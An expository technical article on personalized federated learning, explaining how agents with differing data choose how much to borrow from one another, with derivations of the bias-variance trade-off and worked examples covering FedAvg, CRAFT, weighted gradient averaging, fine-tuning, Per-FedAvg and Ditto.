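# Personalized federated learning and the choice of collaborators

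## How does personalized federated learning differ from standard federated learning?

Federated learning lets many parties train a machine learning model together without pooling their raw data. It is best known for training next-word prediction on phones, and hospitals can use it to train models that read scans. Standard federated learning produces one model for all parties, while personalized federated learning produces a model for each party, using what the other parties contribute only as far as it improves results on that party's own data.

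An *agent* is one participant, with its own data and its own loss to minimise (many papers say "client"). A model is a function whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector $x$. The *loss* $\ell(x,\xi)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $x$ does on one example $\xi$, for instance how little probability a keyboard gave to the word the user then typed. Agent $i$'s examples come from its own *data distribution* $\mathcal{D}_i$, the pattern of data it will go on meeting, of which it holds only a sample. Its *local objective* is the expected loss over that distribution:

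$$f_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}_i}[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

Training lowers $f_i$ in small steps against its gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$, the direction in which $f_i$ rises fastest. An agent has only samples, so it cannot compute this gradient exactly and instead estimates it from a few examples. This *stochastic gradient* is right on average but has some random error each time. *Variance* is the size of that error, and averaging over more samples shrinks it. *Bias* is error that averaging does not remove. Agent $j$'s stochastic gradients are right on average for $f_j$, so if $f_j$ differs from $f_i$, agent $i$ can still step in the wrong direction however many of them it averages.

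### One round of federated averaging

The term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm both come from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind: no single phone's data resembles the population's, some people type far more than others, and uploads are slow, so the scarce resource is the number of times the phones must talk to the server. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, repeats this round:

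1. The server picks a random subset of agents and sends each of them the current *global model*.
2. Each chosen agent starts from that model and takes several gradient steps on its own data.
3. Each sends the resulting local model back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the local models, weighting agent $i$ by its share $n_i/n$ of the examples, and the average becomes the new global model.

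If each agent took only one step, on all its data, the round would equal one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. With several steps this is no longer true, and the average of two neural networks can be useless. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random parameters and got a bad model. When the two started from the same parameters, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg meets this condition because every agent starts the round from the same global model.

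This greatly reduced communication. On a digit-recognition task with the data shuffled evenly over 100 agents, a network needed 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 626 when agents took one step per round. When most agents held only two of the ten digits, the reduction was smaller, from 483 rounds to 173. On the lines of Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as an agent, the number of rounds fell from 3,906 to 41. In all these experiments, McMahan and colleagues measured accuracy on one test set for all agents. This is the natural way to evaluate a shared model, but it doesn't show how well the model worked for any particular agent.

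### One shared optimum or one for each agent

The problem that FedAvg addresses is to find a single $x$ that makes the average local objective small:

$$\min_{x}\; F(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x).$$

This is the equal-weight form in the large survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*; the original version weights agents by their number of examples and averages over the examples they have stored. The personalized problem, as Even, Massoulié and Scaman (2022), in *Sample Optimality and All-for-all Strategies in Personalized Federated and Collaborative Learning*, state it, gives every agent its own minimisation:

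$$\min_{x_i}\; f_i(x_i)\qquad\text{for each } i=1,\dots,N.$$

On paper the change is one subscript. Standard federated learning is the personalized problem plus the requirement that $x_1=x_2=\dots=x_N$.

An example with two agents and a one-parameter model shows how requiring all agents to share one model can hurt each of them. Let $f_A(x)=x^2$ and $f_B(x)=(x-10)^2$, so A's optimum is 0 and B's is 10. The average of the two losses is lowest at 5, where each agent has a loss of 25. With a *personalized model*, each could have a loss of 0. FedAvg remains at 5 because, with a step size of 0.1, A moves to 4, B moves to 6, and the server averages them back to 5. Collecting more data would not help, because the error is bias. Weighting the agents by how much data they hold does not solve the problem either. If A holds nine tenths of the examples, the shared optimum moves to 1, where A's loss falls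 to 1 but B's rises to 81.

Differences between agents, or *heterogeneity*, also cause a separate problem. During a round, each local model drifts towards its own agent's optimum, which can slow FedAvg down or lead it away from the best global model. Remedies such as FedProx, which adds a penalty for straying far from the global model, help the agents reach 5 more reliably, but they don't affect whether 5 is useful to them.

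Avent and colleagues asked, "is training a single global model even the right goal?" In their extreme case, each agent has examples of only one label. A good global model may be very hard to train, but each agent needs only a model that always predicts its own label. They also listed reasons to prefer a single model. Agents with no data of their own need a model from elsewhere, and engineers can check a single model by hand before release.

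If A had exact gradients, it could reach its best value, 0, without talking to anyone. Agents gain from each other's gradients only because their own are noisy, as Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*. A phone with thirty typed sentences may end up far from its best model because its sample happens to be unrepresentative. Data from a similar user can then bring it closer, though it also introduces some bias. The baseline for any personalized method is therefore *local training*, in which an agent trains alone on its own data. When collaboration leaves an agent worse off than local training, this is called *negative transfer*. How much an agent should borrow depends on how the reduction in variance compares with the added bias, and the next section gives the formula.

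### The ways in which agents differ

Agents may differ in their inputs. Two hospitals can have different scanners and patients of different ages, although the correct reading of any given scan is the same in both. One model can serve both hospitals well if it is flexible enough. A small model has to be less accurate on some scans, and which scans those should be depends on the hospital.

Labels can differ between agents in two ways. The mix of labels may differ, as when one hospital sees mostly healthy patients and another mostly sick ones, or when most agents in the digit experiment held only two digits. More seriously, the right answer for the same input may differ. After "see you at the", one person types "gym" and another types "office", and a single model with no information about who is typing cannot be right for both.

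Clients may have different loss functions even when their data follow the same distribution. A screening clinic may count a missed tumour as far worse than a false alarm, while a surgical unit deciding whether to operate weighs the two errors differently.

The amount of data an agent has doesn't change its best model, but it does change the variance of its estimate, and so how much it needs help. An agent with fifty examples can gain a lot from a similar agent with a million, which gains little in return. Agents can also differ in architecture, as when a cheap phone can run only a small network and a new one can run a large network. FedAvg can't average the two models because they have different numbers of parameters, so the agents must share something other than whole models.

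*Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (Zhang and Azizan, 2025) groups part of this list into two kinds of heterogeneity. In its setting, each agent must solve a linear system $\bar{A}^i x^i=\bar{b}^i$ from noisy observations. *Environment heterogeneity* means that agents draw their observations from different distributions, and *objective heterogeneity* means that they would attach different targets to the same observation. Standard federated learning instead solves the averaged system $\bar{A}^0x=\bar{b}^0$. In the example above, A's equation is $x=0$, B's is $x=10$, and the averaged equation is $x=5$.

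### All-for-one and all-for-all

Even and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the *all-for-one* setting, a single agent $i$ minimises $f_i$ using gradients from all the others. In the *all-for-all* setting, every agent minimises its own objective at the same time, using what the others send.

The all-for-one and all-for-all settings differ in where the helpers compute their gradients. Suppose A's current model is 2, B's is 9, and A's own gradient is 4. In all-for-one, where the agents serve A alone, B computes its gradient at A's model and sends $2(2-10)=-16$. This gradient is biased because it comes from B's function instead of A's. In all-for-all, where each agent also trains its own model, B computes its gradient at 9 and sends $2(9-10)=-2$. This gradient comes from the wrong function and is computed at the wrong model, so Even and colleagues call such gradients doubly biased. The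 advantage of all-for-all is that it needs fewer gradients. With 100 agents, it takes 100 per step, while running all-for-one for each agent would take 10,000 because every agent would have to compute a gradient at every agent's model.

Their all-for-all algorithm updates every agent at once:

$$x_i^{k+1}=x_i^k-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}\,g_j^k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_j^k$ is the stochastic gradient that agent $j$ computed at its own model in step $k$, and the *collaboration weight* $W_{ij}$ sets how much agent $i$ uses what agent $j$ sends. If $W_{ii}=1$ and all other weights are 0, this is local training. If every weight is $1/N$ and all agents start from the same model, their models never separate, and the result is standard federated learning with one step per round. Personalized methods of this type work between those two ends, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing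 $W$.

Choosing collaborators for each participant is practical in some federations and impractical in others. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, distinguish *cross-silo* federated learning, whose agents are organisations and usually number within a hundred, from *cross-device* federated learning, whose agents are mostly phones and can number in the millions. A hospital in a cross-silo project is identifiable, almost always online and able to take part in every round, so the others can learn over time whether collaborating with it helps them. According to Avent and colleagues, a phone probably takes part in a given training task only once, the server cannot contact it individually, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out. A table with a weight for every pair of participants would have 10,000 entries for 100 hospitals and $10^{14}$ for ten million phones,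 and hardly any phone would return often enough to use its row.

### Standard federated learning in 2026

Standard federated learning is in everyday use, and much of the recent work on it concerns privacy. Keeping the data on the device does not guarantee privacy, according to a joint paper by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). AEPD and EDPS (2025) warn that an attacker who sees an agent's updates may be able to infer whether a particular record was in its training data, and that nobody should assume the updates or the finished model are anonymous. They add that reconstructing the original data from updates is hard and in most cases may be impossible, so they call for case-by-case assessment. Their paper describes the technology and does not represent an EDPS policy position.

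Google announced a new system for training the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, in a Google Research post of 2 October 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the system in a paper of the same name. Under the old system, phones computed gradients and uploaded them, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, limited what the server could see of any single upload. Now phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form. Only secure hardware on the server can decrypt it, and only to run programs that Google has published in advance. The 2019 survey defined federated learning by the requirement that raw data never leave the agent, whereas Google's newer definition rests on the agent's control over who may process its data and how.

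The new design has performed better than the old one. For a Japanese model, the old system took 38 days and used 8.5 million phones, 24% of those that had been available, favouring phones that were free often or at unpopular hours. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, without that bias. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget (a limit on how much any one phone's data can affect the released model). In a live test, it left typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions unchanged. So far Daly and colleagues have trained models of up to 10 million parameters. The global model now represents a better average because more phones contribute to it, and contribute equally, but each population still gets one shared model.

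Another line of work keeps the single model and tries to stop it from harming particular agents. *CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) compares the update $g_i$ that agent $i$ sends after its local steps with the combined update $g$ that the server applies. It defines a conflict as a negative inner product $\langle g_i,g\rangle$, which means that, to first order, applying $g$ raises agent $i$'s loss. Plain averaging allows this whenever the majority's updates point strongly enough against $g_i$.

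CRAFT replaces the average with a small constrained problem. The server scales the participating agents' updates to length one and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $U$. It then looks for the $g$ closest to a reference direction $\hat{g}$, which is the previous round's update, subject to $Ug=\rho$, where the entries of $\rho$ are the agents' shares of the data. Since those shares are all positive, any solution has a positive inner product with every participating agent's update. The answer has a closed form,

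$$g=\hat{g}+U^{\dagger}(\rho-U\hat{g}),$$

with $U^{\dagger}$ the pseudoinverse of $U$, and the server applies it to each layer of the network separately. It has to see every agent's update individually to do so, which secure aggregation exists to prevent.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 agents and very uneven data on two image-recognition tasks, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The table gives mean accuracy in percent for all agents and for the tenth with the lowest accuracy. FedAvgM is FedAvg with momentum on the server, and ConFIG is an earlier conflict-avoiding rule without the reference direction. Each had the second-best mean on one task.

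| Method | FEMNIST, mean | FEMNIST, worst 10% | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.0 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 1.5 |
| FedAvgM | 65.5 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 4.0 |
| ConFIG | 60.0 | 33.3 | 52.5 | 14.6 |
| CRAFT | 70.6 | 47.4 | 80.6 | 47.9 |

CRAFT's gain for the worst-off agents on CIFAR-10 is striking, but all thirteen methods it was compared with also train a single shared model. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether any agent would have done better training alone, and with data this uneven some might have. Wang and colleagues present CRAFT as a complement to personalization. When they put their rule inside Ditto, which trains a personalized model alongside the shared one, mean accuracy rose by a relative 6% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on the harder CIFAR-100.

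Suppose two agents share a model with one parameter, whose best value is 0 for one agent and 10 for the other. Anywhere between those values, their updates point in opposite directions, so no shared update has a positive inner product with both. With equal weights, CRAFT's formula returns an update of zero, and the model stops wherever it is. A network with millions of parameters usually has a direction that helps a hundred agents at once. But once one agent can gain only at another's expense, the agents can improve further only with separate models.

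## How much should an agent borrow from the others?

Estimating an average is the simplest learning problem, and it has an exact formula for the best tradeoff between variance and bias. Much the same formula applies when agents train models step by step.

### Estimating a mean

Suppose agent 0 is a clinic that wants to know the mean recovery time $\mu_0$ of its patients. Its model is a single number $x$. Its local objective is $f_0(x)=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(x-z)^2]$, where $z$ is the recovery time of a random patient, and this is lowest at $x=\mu_0$. The clinic's own average $\bar X$ is right on average but has variance $V_0$. Another clinic, agent 1, offers its average $\bar Y$, which has variance $V_1$. Its patients differ somewhat, so their true mean is $\mu_0+D$. Agent 0 mixes the two averages with a weight $a$ between 0 and 1:

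$$\hat x=(1-a)\bar X+a\bar Y.$$

On average this estimate equals $\mu_0+aD$, so its bias is $aD$. The two samples are independent, so its variance is $(1-a)^2V_0+a^2V_1$. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

$$E(a)=(1-a)^2V_0+a^2(V_1+D^2).$$

A weight of 0 is local training. As $a$ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

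$$a^*=\frac{V_0}{V_0+V_1+D^2}.$$

This formula depends on the helper only through $V_1+D^2$, the error that agent 0 would make by adopting the helper's average. Adding patients at agent 1 reduces $V_1$ but doesn't change $D^2$.

Suppose every sample has variance 1, so an average of $n$ samples has variance $1/n$. The helper has 1,000 samples and $D=0.3$, which makes $V_1+D^2=0.091$. If agent 0 has 10 samples of its own, the best weight on the helper is 0.52, and the error falls from 0.100 to 0.048. Pooling all 1,010 samples puts a weight of 0.99 on the helper and gives an error of 0.089, which is better than working alone but nearly twice the error of the best mix. If agent 0 has 100 samples, pooling raises the error from 0.010 to 0.075. The best weight is then 0.10, which lowers the error only to 0.009.

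Putting $a^*$ back into the error gives $E(a^*)=(1-a^*)V_0$, so the best weight is also the fraction of the error that collaboration removes. The same result can be written as

$$\frac{1}{E(a^*)}=\frac{1}{V_0}+\frac{1}{V_1+D^2}.$$

With unit-variance samples, $1/V_0$ is the number of samples agent 0 has, so the helper's 1,000 samples are equivalent to $1/0.091\approx 11$ extra samples of agent 0's own. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derived this equivalent sample size for a problem at Google, where a small, carefully selected panel of consumers could borrow from a larger panel of volunteers. Even unlimited helper samples are equivalent to at most $\sigma^2/D^2$ of the agent's own, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one of its samples. This gain doesn't grow with the agent's own data, so eleven extra samples more than double a sample of ten but make almost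 no difference to a sample of a thousand.

### Choosing between pooling and training alone

A cruder strategy is to use either the agent's own average or the helper's, whichever has the smaller error. By the formula above, this can at most double the error of the best mix. With 10 samples the error nearly doubles, from 0.048 for the best mix to 0.091 for the helper's average alone.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a similar result for whole federations with smooth, strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Suppose each agent has about $n$ samples, and let $R^2$ measure how far the agents' best models lie from a common centre. FedAvg is optimal when $R^2$ is below a threshold of order $1/n$, the order of an agent's error when it trains alone, and local training is optimal above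 that threshold. An agent can choose without knowing $R$ by running both and keeping the model with the lower test error.

"Optimal" here means optimal up to constant factors for the hardest federation with a given $R$. A federation of two tight clusters far apart has a large $R$, but every agent still has similar agents to learn from. Weights that differ from pair to pair can then do much better than either FedAvg or local training.

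### Why the agent cannot look up the best weight

*Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the means and variances are finite and the agent's own average has any variance, some positive weight on the helper always lowers the error, however different the helper is. In $E(a)$, a small weight $a$ reduces the variance from the agent's own average by about $2aV_0$, while using the helper adds $a^2(V_1+D^2)$ to the error. For small enough $a$, the added error is smaller than the reduction.

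It even holds for a helper that has no data and always answers 7. In that case $V_1=0$ and $D=7-\mu_0$, and mixing in a little of the 7 lowers the expected error. But agent 0 can't learn anything about recovery times from a constant. To find how much of the 7 to mix in, it would have to know how far 7 is from $\mu_0$, and $\mu_0$ is the quantity it set out to estimate. Grimberg and colleagues acknowledge that their weight depends on unknown quantities and that an agent can't apply the formula directly.

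They also worked out what a wrong weight costs:

$$E(a)=\Big(1+a\big(\tfrac{a}{a^*}-2\big)\Big)V_0.$$

Any positive weight below $2a^*$, where $a^*$ is the best weight, beats local training, and any weight above $2a^*$ does worse. Half the best weight still gives three quarters of the possible gain, but too large a weight can greatly increase the error when $a^*$ is small. In one example, both agents have 100 samples, and their means differ by half a standard deviation. Compared with local training, the best weight, 0.04, reduces the error by 4%. Pooling, which uses a weight of one half, multiplies the error by 6.75.

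The natural remedy is to estimate $D$ from the data as $\bar Y-\bar X$. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that this is hard. The variance of the difference is $V_0+V_1$, which is at least $V_0$, so estimating the helper's bias is at least as hard as the original problem of estimating $\mu_0$. In the example with 10 own samples, the estimate of $D$ has a standard error of 0.32 when the true value is 0.3, so agent 0 could not tell this helper from one with the same mean as its own, or from one twice as far away.

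Oberst and colleagues studied what happens when the agent plugs its estimate into the formula anyway:

$$\hat a=\frac{V_0}{(\bar Y-\bar X)^2+V_0+V_1}.$$

For normally distributed samples with known variances, this rule lowers the error in the example with 10 own samples from 0.100 to about 0.076, a little under half of the gain from the best weight. With 100 own samples it raises the error from 0.010 to about 0.012. The estimated weight is largest when $\bar X$ is close to $\bar Y$, and with $D=0.3$ that tends to happen when $\bar X$ is already off in the helper's direction. The rule then moves the estimate further in that direction.

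Oberst and colleagues proved that when the two estimates are independent and their variances known, the plug-in rule's error never exceeds 2.25 times that of the agent's own estimate, whatever the bias. Pooling has no such limit. They also found that the plug-in rule does the most harm at intermediate bias. In a simulation with equally precise estimates, it stopped helping when the bias reached about two standard errors of the agent's own estimate. For most of the rules they compared, the harm was greatest at three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to matter but still hard to detect. A very different helper does little harm because the difference is easy to detect and the rule gives that helper almost no weight.

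Chen, Owen and Shi simulated this case, with 100 of the agent's own samples and 1,000 from the helper, and compared several ways of choosing the weight. Of the data-driven methods, the plug-in rule had the smallest maximum error. The largest came from running a statistical test for a difference and pooling the samples if the test found none. None of the methods beat the agent's own average at every level of bias, and Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that no estimator can do so for a single normal mean.

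### Why larger models make the weight easier to learn

Stein's result holds for one number, but models have many. Suppose the agent estimates $d$ numbers, each with variance $V_0$, for a total squared error of $dV_0$. To choose one weight for all of them, it needs only one more quantity, the total squared distance $D^2$ between its vector of means and the helper's. It can estimate $D^2$ by subtracting the expected contribution of noise from $\|\bar Y-\bar X\|^2$. If the helper has plenty of data and the same means, this estimate has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2d}\,V_0$, which is larger than the agent's total squared error when $d=1$ but less than 5% of it when $d=1000$.

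Chen, Owen and Shi proved that a data-driven weight gives a lower error than the agent's own data alone at every level of bias, for linear regression with normal errors, at least five coefficients and at least ten spare observations. The guarantee applies to the total error over all coefficients, so a particular coefficient can still be estimated less accurately.

Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet (2026), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, built a federated method on this effect. Each agent turns its data into a long vector of averages (of randomly chosen cosine functions of the data, a few hundred or a thousand of them) and sends it once. Agent 0 then looks for weights that make the mixture of everyone's vectors close to its own true vector. With one helper and one number, the core of the criterion is

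$$a^2(\bar Y-\bar X)^2+2(1-a)V_0.$$

The first term alone would favour $a=0$, because the agent's own average fits its own data perfectly. The second term increases as the agent relies more on its own noisy data. On average the sum equals $E(a)$ plus the constant $V_0$, so minimising it approximately minimises the true error. The full method adds a penalty that guards against choosing weights that look good only by chance.

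Fermanian and colleagues proved that their learned weights do at least as well as local training, up to terms that become small when the data are high-dimensional and the agent has enough samples. The proof requires losses of a certain form, which covers ridge regression exactly and many other models only approximately. They tested the method on 100 agents with ten data points each, split into two groups whose regression coefficients had opposite signs. When the agents within a group were alike, the method borrowed within the group and beat local training. When they differed enough that averaging over the group did worse than training alone, the method borrowed less, even though it had no information about the groups.

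### Weighted gradient averaging

Most models have no simple average to mix, but agents can mix gradients instead. Chayti, Karimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning*, analysed this in the all-for-one setting, where $N$ helpers compute gradients at agent 0's current model $x_t$. In *weighted gradient averaging*, agent 0 updates its model by

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\Big[(1-a)\,g_0(x_t)+a\sum_{k=1}^{N}\tau_k\,g_k(x_t)\Big],$$

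where $g_k$ is agent $k$'s stochastic gradient and the shares $\tau_k$ add up to 1. The total weight on the helpers is $a$.

Their bound on the result has a variance part and a bias part. If agent $k$'s stochastic gradients have variance $\sigma_k^2$, the mixed gradient has variance at most

$$\tilde\sigma^2(a)=(1-a)^2\sigma_0^2+a^2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\tau_k^2\sigma_k^2.$$

The bias part depends on $\zeta^2$, a bound on the squared distance between the helpers' true gradients and agent 0's, averaged with the shares $\tau_k$. Let $F_t$ be the expected amount by which the loss $f_0(x_t)$ exceeds its minimum. Chayti and colleagues assume that the gradient of $f_0$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that its squared length is at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss, so that the gradient is small only near the minimum. After $T$ steps with a well-chosen step size, their Theorem 4.1 gives

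$$F_T=\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\Big(F_0e^{-\mu T/L}+\frac{L\,\tilde\sigma^2(a)}{\mu^2T}+\frac{a^2\zeta^2}{\mu}\Big),$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The first term is the effect of the starting point, which soon disappears. The variance term shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The bias term does not depend on $T$ at all. For general non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient instead of the excess loss, and there too a term $a^2\zeta^2$ remains.

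Estimating a mean is a special case with $L=\mu=1$ and $\zeta^2=D^2$. With one helper, the last two terms become $\tilde\sigma^2(a)/T+a^2D^2$, which is the earlier error $E(a)$ for agents with $T$ samples each.

### Why more training does not remove the bias

The two agents with $f_A(x)=x^2$ and $f_B(x)=(x-10)^2$ show what happens. If A trains with weight $a$ on B's gradients, its average step follows

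$$(1-a)\cdot 2x+a\cdot 2(x-10)=2(x-10a).$$

This is zero at $x=10a$, so with $a=0.1$ A's model settles at 1 instead of 0. In general, the mixed gradient is an unbiased gradient of a different function, $(1-a)f_0+a\sum_k\tau_kf_k$, so longer training brings the model closer to that function's minimum.

Smaller steps do not help either. In the proof, the change in loss over one step satisfies

$$F_{t+1}\le F_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_0(x_t)\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\,a^2\zeta^2+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\tilde\sigma^2(a).$$

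The noise term contains $\eta^2$ and the progress term contains $\eta$, so small steps make the noise negligible by comparison. The bias term also contains $\eta$, so smaller steps do not reduce it relative to the progress term. Once the squared gradient has fallen to $a^2\zeta^2$, the inequality no longer guarantees any progress.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved that this floor remains whatever the step size, and gave an example in which training ends exactly on it. For the two agents above, $\zeta^2=400$ and $\mu=2$, so the paper's bound on the remaining excess loss, $a^2\zeta^2/(2\mu)$, is $100a^2$, which equals A's loss at $x=10a$. If a loss has a constant slope far from its minimum, a constant bias stronger than that slope can push the model away from the minimum forever.

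Bias is less harmful if it vanishes at agent 0's optimum. If a helper's loss is a scaled copy of agent 0's, $f_1=s f_0$, the two gradients differ everywhere except at the shared minimum, so $\zeta^2=0$ and training can still reach that minimum. Chayti and colleagues describe this kind of difference with a further parameter $m$, which is $(1-s)^2$ here. A positive $m$ limits the weight to less than $1/\sqrt m$ and makes the speedup less than linear. They get a linear speedup from weighted gradient averaging only when $m$ and $\zeta^2$ are both zero, meaning the helpers are copies of agent 0.

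### The best weight in long training

For $N$ helpers with the same variance $\sigma_0^2$ as agent 0 and the same bias $\zeta^2$, and with $m=0$, the weight that minimises the bound is

$$a^*=\Big(1+\frac1N+\frac{\mu\zeta^2T}{L\sigma_0^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

As $T$ grows, the last term in the bracket grows and $a^*$ goes to zero. The table follows the mean-estimation example through training. There are 100 helpers, whose means all lie 0.3 above agent 0's, and each agent draws one fresh sample per step. After ten steps agent 0 has 10 samples of its own and the helpers have supplied 1,000, so the top row matches the earlier result for 10 own samples.

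| Steps | Error alone | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at fixed weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.52 | 0.048 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.011 | 0.00099 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.0011 | 0.00010 | 0.00098 |

A weight of 0.1 is best at 100 steps, but at 10,000 steps it leaves agent 0 with almost ten times the error of training alone. Even with the weight retuned for each length of training, the helpers benefit agent 0 only as much as a fixed number of extra steps would, about $L\sigma_0^2/(\mu\zeta^2)$. In this example that is 11, as before.

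Each step here uses a fresh sample. If an agent instead passes a thousand times over the same fifty examples, its own data still leave it with the variance of fifty samples, so help from other agents can remain valuable however long it trains. The best weight on other agents goes to zero for agents that keep collecting data, such as a hospital that sees new patients every day.

The best choice of helpers also depends on the training length $T$. The best shares $\tau_k$ minimise a sum over helpers of a variance term, divided by $T$, and a bias term. When training is short, they spread the weight over many helpers to average out their noise. As $T$ grows, the variance term shrinks, and all the weight goes to the helpers with the smallest bias. *SP-CACW* (2026) gives a similar rule, in which a helper's weight is inversely proportional to its variance and drops to zero once its bias passes a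 threshold.

Chayti and colleagues checked the floor on the loss in a simulation with a noisy quadratic loss. Even when the helpers had a weight of 0.001, the final loss rose with $\zeta^2$, and only a weight of zero would have removed the effect. They therefore proposed a method that estimates the helpers' bias from past gradients and subtracts it, instead of just giving it less weight.

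## How can agents train together and still keep different models?

An agent that weights each helper separately must estimate every helper's bias. Most early personalized methods avoid this by having all agents train something in common, such as a whole model or some of its layers, which each agent then adapts using its own data. The agent only has to choose how much to adapt. Below, $w$ is the global model and $x_i$ is agent $i$'s personalized model.

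### Fine-tuning the global model

In the simplest method, the agents first train a global model with FedAvg, and then each agent continues from it with gradient steps on its own data alone. They share the whole model in the first stage and nothing in the second.

The number of local steps sets how much of the global model survives. Take again the clinic that estimates its patients' mean recovery time. Suppose the global model is 24 days, while the clinic's own nine patients took 20 days on average. After $s$ steps of size $\eta$, the clinic's model is

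$$x=20+(1-\eta)^s(24-20),$$

so $(1-\eta)^s$ is the weight on the global model. With $\eta=0.25$ the model moves to 23, then 22.25, then 21.7 days, and eventually to 20. The loss on the nine patients falls at every step, so the clinic can't use it to decide when to stop. If the true mean is 22, the later steps do harm, and a clinic that never stops ends up with the model it would have had from local training. A neural network has many minima, so its starting point can still matter after long fine-tuning, but it can overfit a small dataset in the same way.

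*Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) tested fine-tuning with 100 agents that each held 500 photographs from two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The global model had an accuracy of 42.7% on the agents' own test data. Accuracy rose to 87.7% after each agent retrained the network's last layer for ten passes over its data, but local training reached 89.8%. Local training probably did better because two classes are easy to tell apart with only 500 examples. When each agent had five classes, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 73.7% against 70.7% for local training.

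### Choosing a better starting point

FedAvg looks for the model with the lowest average loss before fine-tuning. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, looked for the one with the lowest average loss after it. Their method, Per-FedAvg, takes the idea from meta-learning, where the aim is a starting point from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. Its objective is

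$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f_i\big(w-\alpha\nabla f_i(w)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the one step that each agent will take on its own data.

Suppose agents A and B have losses $f_A(x)=x^2$ and $f_B(x)=4(x-10)^2$, and each fine-tunes a shared model with one gradient step, using step size $\alpha=0.1$. B's loss is steeper, so the step takes B four fifths of the way to its optimum and A only one fifth. Before fine-tuning, the average loss is lowest at 8, close to B's optimum, also because B's loss is steeper. But B can correct most of its error in one step and A can't, so the average loss after fine-tuning is lowest when they start from 2.

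| Starting point | A's loss after one step | B's loss after one step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (FedAvg objective) | 41.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| 5 (first-order shortcut, below) | 16.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 (Per-FedAvg) | 2.6 | 10.2 | 6.4 |

If the two losses were equally steep parabolas, both objectives would have their minimum at 5, and Per-FedAvg would do no better than fine-tuning the ordinary global model.

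A round looks like a FedAvg round, with the same uploads, except that each agent descends on its share of the new objective. The gradient of that share is

$$\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2f_i(w)\big)\,\nabla f_i\big(w-\alpha\nabla f_i(w)\big).$$

The agent takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and multiplies it by a matrix of second derivatives. For a network with a million parameters, that matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, so Fallah and colleagues tried two approximations. The first-order approximation omits the matrix, while the other estimates the product of the matrix and the gradient from the difference between two more gradients.

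In the example, the matrix is a single number, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Leaving it out moves the solution from 2 to 5. The error is small when $\alpha$ is small, because both numbers are then close to 1.

Experiments by Fallah and colleagues followed this pattern. They gave 50 agents very different mixes of CIFAR-10 classes and measured accuracy after one local step. With $\alpha=0.001$ and ten local updates per round, FedAvg followed by that step reached 40.5%, the shortcut 47.0% and the difference method 50.4%. With $\alpha=0.01$ and four updates per round, the shortcut fell to 25.3%, below FedAvg's 36.0%, while the difference method reached 46.3%. The network was small, and for all three methods the last step used test data, which an agent wouldn't have in practice, so the numbers are useful mainly for ranking the methods.

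In Per-FedAvg, each agent still takes the personalization step alone. An agent whose optimum is far from the shared model can't reach it in one step, and an agent with few examples takes that step along a noisy gradient.

### A penalty for moving away from the global model

Instead of limiting the number of steps, an agent can pay a price for distance. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, had each agent solve

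$$\min_{x_i}\; f_i(x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x_i-w^*\|^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the best global model. The penalty strength $\lambda$ moves the solution between local training, at $\lambda=0$, and the global model, as $\lambda\to\infty$.

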